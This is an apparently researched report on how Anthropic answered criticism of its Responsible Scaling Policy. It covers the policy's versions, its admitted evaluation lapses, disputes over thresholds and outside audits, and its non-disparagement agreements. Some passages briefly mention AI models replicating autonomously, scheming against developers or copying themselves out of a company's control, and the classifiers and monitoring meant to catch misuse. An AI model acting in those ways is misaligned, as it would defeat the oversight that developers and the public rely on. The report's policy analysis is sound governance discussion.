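# How Anthropic has answered public criticism of its Responsible Scaling Policy

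## The policy, its versions and the ways Anthropic answers critics

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, manages catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic first published it in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy is voluntary, although *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) notes that it may also serve some regulatory requirements. "Catastrophic" covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A separate usage policy covers fraud, misinformation and similar harms.

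The idea for the policy came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic credits in the second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that regulators would learn from it. Changes to the wording therefore matter more, because other companies may follow them. After the 2026 rewrite, GovAI worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

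### How an if-then commitment works

Until 2026, the policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability, Anthropic had to have particular safeguards in place, and it had to delay training or release if it did not.

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards that Anthropic pledges to apply if a model reaches certain capabilities. Each level includes deployment safeguards against misuse by users and security safeguards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). In October 2024, the baseline for every Anthropic model was ASL-2, which included a published usage policy, training against harmful answers, a bug bounty, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 adds protection against determined misuse and against weight theft by non-state attackers. Version 1.0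 also used the term to classify models, so a model could be "ASL-2", but since version 2.0 it has applied only to safeguards.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards are no longer enough. In Anthropic's 2024 wording, a model crosses the threshold that leads to ASL-3 when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background.

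Suppose Anthropic trains a new model that knows a good deal of virology. Under version 2.0, the company first checks whether the model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. If "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as raw computation, has increased fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated, staff carry out a comprehensive assessment. They map who might misuse the model, how, and which missing skills currently hold those people back. They then have to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could add later.

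Anthropic must treat the model as able to help build a weapon unless it can show that the model is safely below that threshold. The company then upgrades to ASL-3 and assesses whether the new safeguards hold up against persistent attempts at misuse and theft. It also runs a second capability assessment to make sure that the model does not already need ASL-4. It may release the model only after these steps. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic must reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level by other means. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reproduces a blunter passage from the original 2023 text, which said that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

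Anthropic has since put ASL-3 protections in place, and in version 3.4 it promises to maintain or improve them. They include classifiers (separate models that screen what users type and what Claude answers), controlled exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls. The policy still has a weapons threshold, but a narrower one that covers chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons.

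The form of the promise changed more. Version 3.4 has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the biological-weapons row, the first column lists the ASL-3 protections, and the second lists a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to provide that argument too, but does not guarantee it. For future capability levels, the company no longer uses fixed lists of controls, which it came to regard as too rigid, and "ASL" now describes only protections that already exist.

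Anthropic's staff make judgements at every stage of this procedure. The company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Until recently, outsiders had little besides the published wording to hold it to, which is probably why so many of the disputes are about a footnote or a dropped sentence.

### The versions

The dates in the table below come from the changelog in version 3.4 of the policy and from Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates. A Risk Report is a periodic public assessment of the risk from Anthropic's models. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a published list of safety goals. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is an Anthropic governance body that the board consults on changes to the policy.

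| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with safety levels for both models and safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability thresholds and required safeguards as separate concepts; less prescriptive rules for tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold for help to state programmes; AI research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance |
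| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite: Risk Reports, Frontier Safety Roadmap, company plans apart from industry recommendations, end of the unilateral pause commitment |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
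| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the LTBT to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated-research threshold revised again; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; duty to disclose that redactions exist |

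Anthropic published four versions of the policy in the first twenty-nine months and five in the next four and a half months. The later revisions are mostly small, but a clause that a critic objects to in April may be worded differently by July, so an argument about "the RSP" is unclear without a version number.

Version 3.4 was apparently still current in mid-November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August Risk Report. This evidence is weak, since it comes from a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, but no later version is known.

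### The critics

Several critics recur in these disputes. SaferAI is a Paris-based non-profit that rates AI companies on how they manage risk. Zach Stein-Perlman set up AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked what the companies were doing about safety. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains the web forum LessWrong, where much of the argument has taken place. Garrison Lovely is a journalist who covers the AI companies, partly in his newsletter, *Obsolete*.

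The fifth is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April 2026, he argued that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that other people had relied on, but he thanked the company for saying openly that it was changing course. In a companion post on the details of version 3.0, he set the broken promises aside and judged the policy as a new document. He concluded that readers should treat it as a plan of action, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

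Critics who think the pledges were sound and Anthropic abandoned them need a different answer from critics who never thought a voluntary policy could bind a company under commercial pressure.

### Four kinds of answer

Anthropic included an address for feedback in version 2.0 of the policy, but the public replies to its critics have appeared elsewhere, and some carry more authority than others.

Official posts on the company's website are its most authoritative explanations. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0, for example, uses "we" throughout and explains what the company thought had and had not worked in the earlier policy. The log of updates and the Risk Reports also belong in this category. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. Nobody at the company can easily disown such texts later, but Anthropic decides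 which objections to address and can pass over an awkward one without anyone noticing.

Spokespeople and executives also speak for the company in the press. Their statements tend to be short, and journalists choose which sentences appear. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer repeated the remark with an ellipsis in the middle. The gist is clear enough, but a secondhand quotation with words missing is a poor basis for a fine point about the policy.

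Anthropic staff also answer critics in their own names, on forums and social media. These comments are often the most detailed and candid answers a critic gets, and the hardest to attribute. For example, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish to a METR study of how fast the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic had redacted much of the underlying data. "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work," McCandlish wrote, adding that he thought the company had made the right call. Those are his own views, but in the same post he describes company decisions, writing about what "we determined" and a report that "we plan to share". It is sensible to read such comments sentence by sentence, treating the "we" sentences as evidence of what Anthropic did or intends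 and the "I" sentences as evidence of what one well-placed person thinks.

The weight of a statement also depends on the speaker's role and history at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, whom Mowshowitz names as an advocate of version 3.0, joined Anthropic after it had made the commitments that version 3.0 removed. His defence of the change is therefore informed testimony about the new policy but weaker testimony about what his colleagues meant by the old one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on his personal website, chief executive Amodei (2026) announced several safety measures that Anthropic had already taken and called them "steps which we hope to formalize over time". An essay by the head of the company is hardly a private opinion, but by his own account the steps were not yet formal.

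A statement in a blog post or forum comment would become an RSP commitment through the fourth kind of answer, a revision of the policy text. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the LTBT. Blog posts and forum comments don't have to go through this process. If an employee's comment and the policy text disagree about what Anthropic has committed to, the text should take precedence. However, a revision can explain very little. The changelog records what changed and often gives a reason, but it seldom shows who asked for the change.

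Anthropic's answers may concede a criticism or reject it with reasons, and they often do some of each. No public reply to other criticisms has turned up. The lack of a public reply is weak evidence for any conclusion, because Anthropic may have replied in private, or nobody there may have read the criticism.

### When a revision counts as a reply

This report counts a revision in the table of versions as a response to outside feedback only where Anthropic says it was one. A clause sometimes changes a few months after someone criticizes it, but Anthropic also revises the policy because its own staff find a rule unworkable or because a new model makes a threshold urgent, and outsiders can't tell these cases apart. In every other case, the evidence shows at most that the change followed the criticism. This approach will miss some real influence, since a company has little reason to advertise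 that a critic made it change its policy, but guessing at motives would produce worse errors.

Version 3.1 narrowly passes the test. In its log of updates, Anthropic wrote that after version 3.0 "readers noted two areas on which our language could be clarified". One was the threshold for automated AI research, which a reader could have taken to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity when Anthropic meant a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The other was whether the company could still pause development where the policy did not require it. In the changelog inside the policy document, Anthropic wrote that the change to the threshold "reflects further discussion" and involves "some substantive changes", without mentioning readers. According to the log, neither clarification significantly alters the substance. The log does not name the readers, so this evidence does not show which critics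 prompted the changes.

For version 2.0, Anthropic thanked "many external groups" for their guidance on the policy. Outsiders therefore had some influence, but Anthropic did not connect any group with any clause, so the acknowledgement does not show that a given change answered a given complaint. It is also unclear whether version 3.4 answered outside criticism. Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold again because of "further issues that have come up in discussion", and that discussion may have been entirely internal.

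## The 2024 reflections, the admitted lapses and the October rewrite

Anthropic first publicly reviewed the policy on 20 May 2024, eight months after publishing it and shortly before an intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described fairly candidly what staff had found useful and what had given them trouble. On 15 October the company released version 2.0 with a list of four ways it had failed to follow version 1.0. The argument since then has been about the remedy, because Anthropic also changed several of the rules it had just admitted breaking.

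### The May 2024 reflections

Anthropic reported that a written policy on catastrophic risks had been "extremely valuable". The policy gave staff a common basis for arguing about project timelines, headcount and threat models, and carrying it out raised questions they might otherwise have missed. The security team used the policy's targets to decide what to work on first. By then about 8% of employees were doing security-related work. Anthropic also had an Alignment Stress Testing team, whose job included looking for weaknesses in the company's evaluations.

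The trouble was partly in the wording, which was ambiguous in some passages and in others set very specific requirements on questions that researchers had not settled. The tests had problems too. Question-and-answer sets are quick to run but can be a poor guide to real-world risk. Trials comparing people who can use the model with people who have only a search engine are more relevant to misuse, but they take a long time and need enough participants to give a clear result.

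Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best with good prompts, tools and extra training, was harder still. A poor score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get a good one, and Anthropic admitted that it could not guarantee that they had. It also saw no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

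In the same post, Anthropic defended its attempts to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, a practice it would largely give up five months later. It argued that clear commitments of this kind help a company resist "production pressures" to relax its standards, even if the thresholds end up somewhat crude or arbitrary. The company hoped to find a way to weigh more kinds of evidence and still make commitments that outsiders could verify. It was already leaning towards flexibility on safeguards, where it expected to outline the protections in general terms and then set a standard of proof that they would have to meet before use.

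An Anthropic employee who signed his note "Zac" posted the text on LessWrong. In the thread, *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a reader asked what the company meant by "red lines" and "yellow lines". The employee explained that a model that passes a red-line test needs the next level of safeguards. A yellow-line test is an easier stand-in, which any model capable of passing the red-line test should also pass. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic would have to pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards, or until it had designed and run new tests showing that the model was still below the red line. Designing new tests is sensible if the yellow-line test was oversensitive, but Anthropic's own staff would decide whether it was.

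Another reader asked about a forecast in the company's evaluation report on its Claude 3 Opus model. Staff had informally estimated that three more months of work on elicitation, with no further pretraining, would give the model a roughly 30% chance of passing the yellow line for autonomous replication (surviving and copying itself without human help), and the same chance of passing at least one of the yellow lines on weapons. The reader wanted to know how high such a forecast would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as crossed. The employee thought it reasonable to continue at almost any forecast, because the yellow lines already left a margin and tying a pause to the forecasts could badly distort them. That is a fair concern, since people who know that a high number will halt the company have a reason to give a low one. He also cautioned that the 30% was not a confident estimate,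 because his own contribution to it had allowed for yellow lines that the company had yet to write.

Other questions got less detailed answers. Anthropic had promised assurance mechanisms to validate its safeguards publicly or through "disinterested experts". Asked what this meant in practice, the employee mentioned the safety evaluations that the company already reported to the US government and added, "We do our best." A reader also asked whether the rule to test every three months applied during a model's training. No reply has turned up, and in October the three-month rule was first on Anthropic's list of lapses.

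### Four lapses and their fixes

Anthropic found the lapses during its first review of its own compliance. The table mentions best-of-N sampling, in which testers let the model attempt a task many times and keep the best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask it to reason step by step before it answers.

| Lapse | Anthropic's explanation | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished the latest evaluations 3 days after the 3-month interval | The delay allowed better elicitation | Clearer definition of the interval, which also grew to 6 months |
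| Staff changed the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy | The old wording was ambiguous about whether the policy also had to change, and the new tasks were a stronger test | Clearer wording, and a promise to clear up ambiguities earlier |
| Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting | An internal report disclosed the gaps, and the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low | Systematic tracking of such gaps |
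| Staff had not explicitly designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer | Existing techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so staff used observation and rough predictions | A note about the problem in the new policy |

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This was a self-assessment, but nobody in the forum threads seriously argued that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold unnoticed.

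The evaluations were three days late, a trivial overrun that a short grace period would have fixed. Anthropic instead doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It explained that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to run evaluations often when they should have been making them more thorough. This explanation is plausible, but the change still weakens the rule.

Zach Stein-Perlman accepted the longer interval for the time being. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), he objected mainly to the word "routinely", which was the only guide in version 2.0 to how often staff would check whether a full assessment was due. An employee on the Alignment Stress Testing team, who had worked on the update, replied that the policy already meant a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman answered that if "routinely" means every two months, staff might check after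 five and a half months, find nothing due, and check again only at seven and a half. He invited the employee to state the six-month limit outright, but no such statement has turned up.

A commenter in the same thread defended part of the change. The old rule apparently set a deadline for finishing the evaluations, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take, while the new one governs when they start. Anthropic wrote that staff should ideally finish within about a month of the trigger. Even if everything runs on time, about seven months could therefore pass between finished assessments, compared with three under the old rule.

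Version 1.0 tied ASL-3 to a 50% success rate on tasks that showed early signs of autonomous replication, with examples in an appendix. Anthropic later used different tasks. Stein-Perlman at first rejected the company's account of this. He thought the policy had been perfectly clear, and that Anthropic had wrongly described a binding ASL-3 threshold as a mere yellow line in the Claude 3 Opus report. He wrote that he would have called this a lie, except that the staff he spoke to genuinely seemed not to understand the issue.

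The Stress Testing employee replied that "yellow line" was the company's internal name for the score at which it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the real threshold. Another commenter checked the old text and mostly agreed with the employee. The threshold applied to a whole class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the five tasks in the appendix were only a sample. Stein-Perlman withdrew the charge with a "mea culpa" and said he had corrected it wherever he had made it in public.

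On the commenter's reading, the test also left little safety margin if the five tasks were a fair sample. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks will pass two or fewer of any five about half the time, so a model at the red line could easily look safe. The commenter suggested that counting a task as passed after one success in ten attempts might have made the test more cautious. If it did not, either the yellow line was badly set or Anthropic had come to think these tasks unusually easy and had not said so.

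Version 2.0 ended the ambiguity largely by removing the text that had caused it, a list of placeholder tasks with a pass mark. Staff therefore no longer have a list they could depart from without updating the policy.

**The missing techniques.** Version 2.0 made this rule stricter. Staff must show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They must also test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability. At minimum, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. However, that minimum mentions neither of the missing techniques, and outsiders cannot see the internal tracking.

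Stein-Perlman did not believe that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. He pointed out that the Claude 3 Opus evaluators themselves had expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. The Stress Testing employee then revised his claim, writing that under-elicitation had been significant but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. He had conceded the point about wording, and the two men had little left to disagree about, since Stein-Perlman had already said he thought the model was unlikely to cross the thresholds.

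Under version 1.0, Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It intended the tests to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them could therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still need 1.5 times as much to become dangerous. If nobody knows how large this safety buffer is, a model could pass one round of tests and become dangerous before the next.

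Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not establish the buffer with confidence. It considered this tolerable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In version 2.0, staff informally forecast how much the results may improve before the next assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer may also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model is only just below a threshold. Although Anthropic can hardly be blamed for dropping a rule it did not know how to follow, the buffer was an important part of the case for testing only at intervals, and the same revision lengthened the interval.

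Only the elicitation fix required more of staff than the rule they had broken. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance, and critics did not object to the better tracking.

### From fixed results to an affirmative case

The largest change in version 2.0, which had little to do with the lapses, was in how Anthropic decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Under version 1.0, a test result was supposed to trigger them. Under version 2.0, staff write a Capability Report arguing that a model is far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If they decide to release the model, they share the decision and the report with the board and the LTBT before the release. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024)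 called this approach more flexible and nuanced, and said "safety case methodologies" inspired it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate.

The change has a good rationale. A fixed test can be badly designed, as the five autonomy tasks probably were, and a broad argument can include evidence that a single score leaves out. The change also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. But in May Anthropic had valued fixed results because they are hard to reinterpret under commercial pressure. It does not appear to have explained why that mattered less by October, when it was five months closer to the models it was worried about.

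SaferAI called the update a "step backwards". Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with descriptions of what it hoped to detect and achieve, so outsiders would have to accept a "trust us to handle it appropriately" approach instead of commitments they could check. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology and the company's risk management matured. He also feared that the new thresholds would be easier to shift as models improved, especially under growing competition.

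Papadatos compared the old 50% success rate on autonomy tasks with the new threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches the new threshold if it can fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic attached a number to the second condition. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, based on yearly growth of 4.2-fold from raw compute, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years of such growth in a single year would be an increase of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000-fold. The threshold is therefore quantitative, but outsiders cannot simply look up whether a model has reached it. Stein-Perlman noted that people can only infer effective compute from noisy benchmark results, and that a company that waits to observe a thousandfold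 increase in a year will by then be progressing even faster. He also calculated that if raw compute kept growing at its usual rate, all the other sources of progress would have to speed up about 2.7 times to reach the threshold, more than the doubling that the definition seems to imply.

A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post assessed SaferAI's charge point by point. The commenter agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher than the old autonomy threshold, that the deployment standard was somewhat weaker, and that the whole policy was vaguer, but did not find the security standard weaker and saw little change in the weapons threshold. The commenter also questioned how precise the old policy had been, since even its 50% figure depended on tasks that another passage called illustrative. SaferAI was right about the direction of the change but overstated the precision of version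 1.0.

A critic of the update made the same complaint more sharply on LessWrong. Anthropic had once seemed to draw red lines, the critic wrote, although even version 1.0 let the company decide afterwards that a test had been too conservative. The critic argued that whether the "if" in the if-then commitment had been met now depended on the personal judgement of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer. Employees would design the tests as they went along, and the results would be read by a chief executive who had strong commercial reasons to release the model.

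Another reader pointed out two mistakes. Version 1.0 had not fully specified its evaluations either, and had not required Anthropic to design them before training. Amodei also could not declare a dangerous model safe on his own, because the procedure starts with a staff report arguing that the model is below the threshold, and he and Kaplan then accept or reject that report. The critic apologized and retracted both points, but stood by a narrower one, that the old policy had at least aimed at objective triggers, such as passing half of the tasks. In the critic's view, Anthropic had probably been judging risk subjectively all along and had now written that practice into the policy.

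The narrower objection is stronger. The correction about Amodei's powers describes the procedure accurately, but the staff who write the report work for him, and they also choose the tests and decide how hard to try on them. An Anthropic employee had conceded much of this in an interview, calling the criticism "valid" and saying that the policy relied heavily on people inside the company carrying it out in good faith. He said that whether researchers had elicited a model's abilities well enough depended on whether they were really trying, and so on the company's culture.

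### Safeguards and autonomous replication

Anthropic treated the ASL-3 safeguards much as it treated the tests. Version 2.0 describes what the protections must achieve and leaves the means open. For deployment, staff must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help from the model, and that the company would find and repair a breach quickly enough to prevent meaningful harm. Anthropic had explained in May that in such a fast-moving field it is often hard to choose the protections, or even how to assess them, ahead of time.

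Anthropic also published descriptions, labelled non-binding, of the safeguards it planned to build, including real-time classifiers and slower monitoring to catch what they miss. Stein-Perlman praised the company for sharing them, since a developer that won't promise particular measures can still publish its plans. He also accepted that exact protections are hard to specify years ahead. But he thought the policy now failed what he called the LeCun test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would be enough even at a company whose leaders didn't share its aims. A promise to be satisfied by one's own argument would fail this test, though a promise to build a particular control might pass.

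One commenter in the thread disagreed that the new standard was vaguer, and thought it clearer on the points that mattered most, such as which attackers the company must defend against and how it would validate its defences. Another participant, who had called the standard too vague, was persuaded and edited the comment to say so. This participant now thought that tying a company to specific measures would waste effort when nobody yet knows which measures are best, but that a strong commitment without specified measures would need external auditors.

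If a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, version 2.0 let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance". The reader who had corrected the LessWrong critic complained that Anthropic could apparently rely on these measures more or less indefinitely. Version 1.0 would at least have called for a detailed post-mortem and a change to the policy in such an emergency.

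Anthropic gave the least explanation for its change to the autonomous replication threshold. In version 1.0, early signs of this ability were enough to make a model ASL-3. In version 2.0, they became a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic promised to test for the checkpoint, to aim to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then or be close to it, to report on its progress, and to work out the safeguards for automated AI research in more detail. The wording of the security promise allows Anthropic to keep it without meeting the standard.

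The LessWrong critic asked why Anthropic had changed the trigger from an already worrying ability to a far more dangerous one. Anthropic's notes on the change described what would happen at the checkpoint but gave no real argument that replication had become less of a concern. One possible reason is that a model that can do a day's programming is not obviously able to survive on its own, and the old tasks may have been too easy. Stein-Perlman observed that, apart from a passing mention of replication, version 2.0 had nothing on models that scheme against their developers or copy themselves out of the company's control. It replaced the old policy's term "containment", which included that danger, with "security".

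### Who should check the work

Outside review was the obvious check on a policy that relied so heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. Stein-Perlman asked for strong third-party audits, but version 2.0 offered less. Anthropic promised to solicit comments from outside experts on its capability and safeguards reports, and to take outside evaluations into account "when available". It also expected independent validation of some of its security work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still make the decisions.

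An Anthropic employee replied to him in the thread that he knew of no third party that could currently perform such an audit, and noted that METR itself had disclaimed the role. He considered third-party auditing "a fabricated option", so he didn't think leaving it out showed a lack of ambition. He added that Anthropic was funding new evaluators to help the field grow.

Stein-Perlman replied that METR had said it was keen to try auditing, but that its earlier work had been confidential and it had lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. Stein-Perlman added that Anthropic could offer better access before release and let METR publish what it found. Someone writing on METR's behalf then said that METR was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. But the companies' limited willingness to share access and information was a bigger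 obstacle than METR's capacity, especially for lighter work such as reviewing a draft policy or placing an observer inside a company. The METR commenter said it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but had nobody to provide it.

The employee's defence largely fails as a general claim, because the would-be auditor had just listed several smaller things it could do. He may still have been right that no organisation could have carried out a complete audit in October 2024. Anthropic had also been more open to outside scrutiny in its May reflections, where it called its own testing "likely incomplete" and hoped for independent organisations that could judge the quality of its claims.

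Another commenter asked why the board or the LTBT did not make the final decision on whether a model needed ASL-3, since either would be more independent than the chief executive. The commenter guessed that Anthropic thought the LTBT too slow or not well enough informed. No answer has turned up. The same commenter thought the new policy was a less useful template for other companies than the old one, because so much of it covered Anthropic's own move from ASL-2 to ASL-3, and suspected that the company had also dropped its promise to define ASL-4 beforehand.

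### Where the argument stood afterwards

Anthropic conceded the four lapses. Through its employees, it also conceded that elicitation had been significantly incomplete and that much depended on good faith. It rejected the old testing schedule as counterproductive, and one employee rejected full outside audits on the grounds that they were unavailable. No reply to SaferAI has turned up, nor has any fuller account of the demotion of autonomous replication. Stein-Perlman read the disclosure about the autonomy tasks as acknowledging an issue he had raised. He may well have prompted the disclosure, but Anthropic did not credit him or anyone else.

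Critics changed their minds mainly about facts. Stein-Perlman dropped his accusation about the yellow line, and the LessWrong critic dropped two claims about the old and new procedures. Both kept their objections to discretion. The LessWrong critic still considered the rewrite a downgrade, and Stein-Perlman still wanted commitments definite enough to compare companies.

SaferAI also remained critical. In a later round of its ratings, according to a press article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, it gave Anthropic 35% for the quality of its risk management. This was the highest score of any company, just ahead of OpenAI's 33%, but it was lower than Anthropic's previous score and SaferAI still classed it as "weak". In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), a SaferAI team that included Papadatos, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other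 high-risk industries. They started from much the same question that Papadatos had raised about version 2.0, namely what such documents commit a company to do.

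## Non-disparagement agreements and internal reports of violations

An Anthropic employee conceded that the policy depends on people inside the company acting in good faith. If some of them don't, the public will probably find out only if a colleague speaks up. In mid-2024, forum writers revealed that Anthropic had paid at least one departing employee to promise not to criticise it. The company admitted using such agreements, and that October it limited them in version 2.0 of the policy.

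### The agreements

The argument over non-disparagement agreements began with OpenAI. According to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing staff since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it. It threatened to take back the vested equity (shares already earned) of anyone who refused. This caused a scandal in May 2024.

Habryka then wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had done something similar. Citing private information he could not share, he alleged that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company, and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad. The secrecy matters because outsiders who don't know about such an agreement may take a former employee's silence as a good sign, when they could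 otherwise discount it.

Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement. He had worked at the company for six months, left in mid-2022 and received a cash payment, with no equity at stake. He wrote that, in hindsight, he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing the money.

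In July 2024 McCandlish, who was then also Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on Anthropic's behalf. He admitted that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He denied that Anthropic had ever tied the terms to vested equity, though Habryka had not alleged that it had.

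McCandlish said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some earlier agreements "were unclear on this point". Habryka replied that this looked like "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention the non-disparagement clause. A former employee whom Anthropic had since released from one such agreement also called its wording "very explicit", but thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

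In a second reply, McCandlish wrote that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Habryka asked him to confirm plainly that it had. No such confirmation has turned up, but Nanda's account leaves little doubt that it did. The charge of lying is much weaker, since someone who had not read the agreements could have written the same sentence in good faith, even though "unclear" was the wrong word for at least one of them.

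Anthropic only partly released past signatories. It let all of them disclose their agreements and promised not to enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. A reader asked whether it would still enforce them on other subjects, and why it would not free past employees from terms it now thought wrong for future ones. No answer has been found. McCandlish invited signatories with concerns to email the human resources department. Nanda asked for a release, and Anthropic freed him from both the non-disparagement clause and the secrecy requirement. A signatory who wanted to criticise the company on another subject, such as its treatment of staff, would apparently have had to ask for a release too.

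It is also unclear how many people signed. One commenter noted that companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, and that at least one employee who left in mid-2023 said he had received no such offer. Habryka asked whether people who resigned had received an offer, but again no answer could be found.

Some readers thought the agreements fairly ordinary. One had received two severance templates for a startup, from an investor's staff and a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. An employee who refused to sign would typically lose some weeks or months of extra pay, far less than OpenAI employees stood to lose. This explains well how the terms got into Anthropic's contracts, but it is a weaker defence of keeping them, because Anthropic presented itself as a company that its own employees could hold to account. McCandlish did not try to defend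 the terms.

Another reader objected to the timing. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic had started removing the terms about a month before it told the public, which it did only after Habryka's post. A later Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, repeats the charge of lying and mentions at least one attempt to push back against the terms.

### The clause on employee agreements

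In version 2.0, Anthropic pledged not to bind current, former or prospective staff to non-disparagement terms that "could impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". Any agreement with a non-disparagement clause must leave the signatory free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The wording is the same in version 3.4, after the rewrite that ended the unilateral pause commitment.

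The pledge still allows Anthropic to pay a departing employee not to criticise its management, products or business dealings, and to keep the rest of the agreement secret, including the size of the payment. The pledge also does not cover ordinary confidentiality terms, so a former employee may be free to raise a concern but unable to reveal the technical details that would make it convincing.

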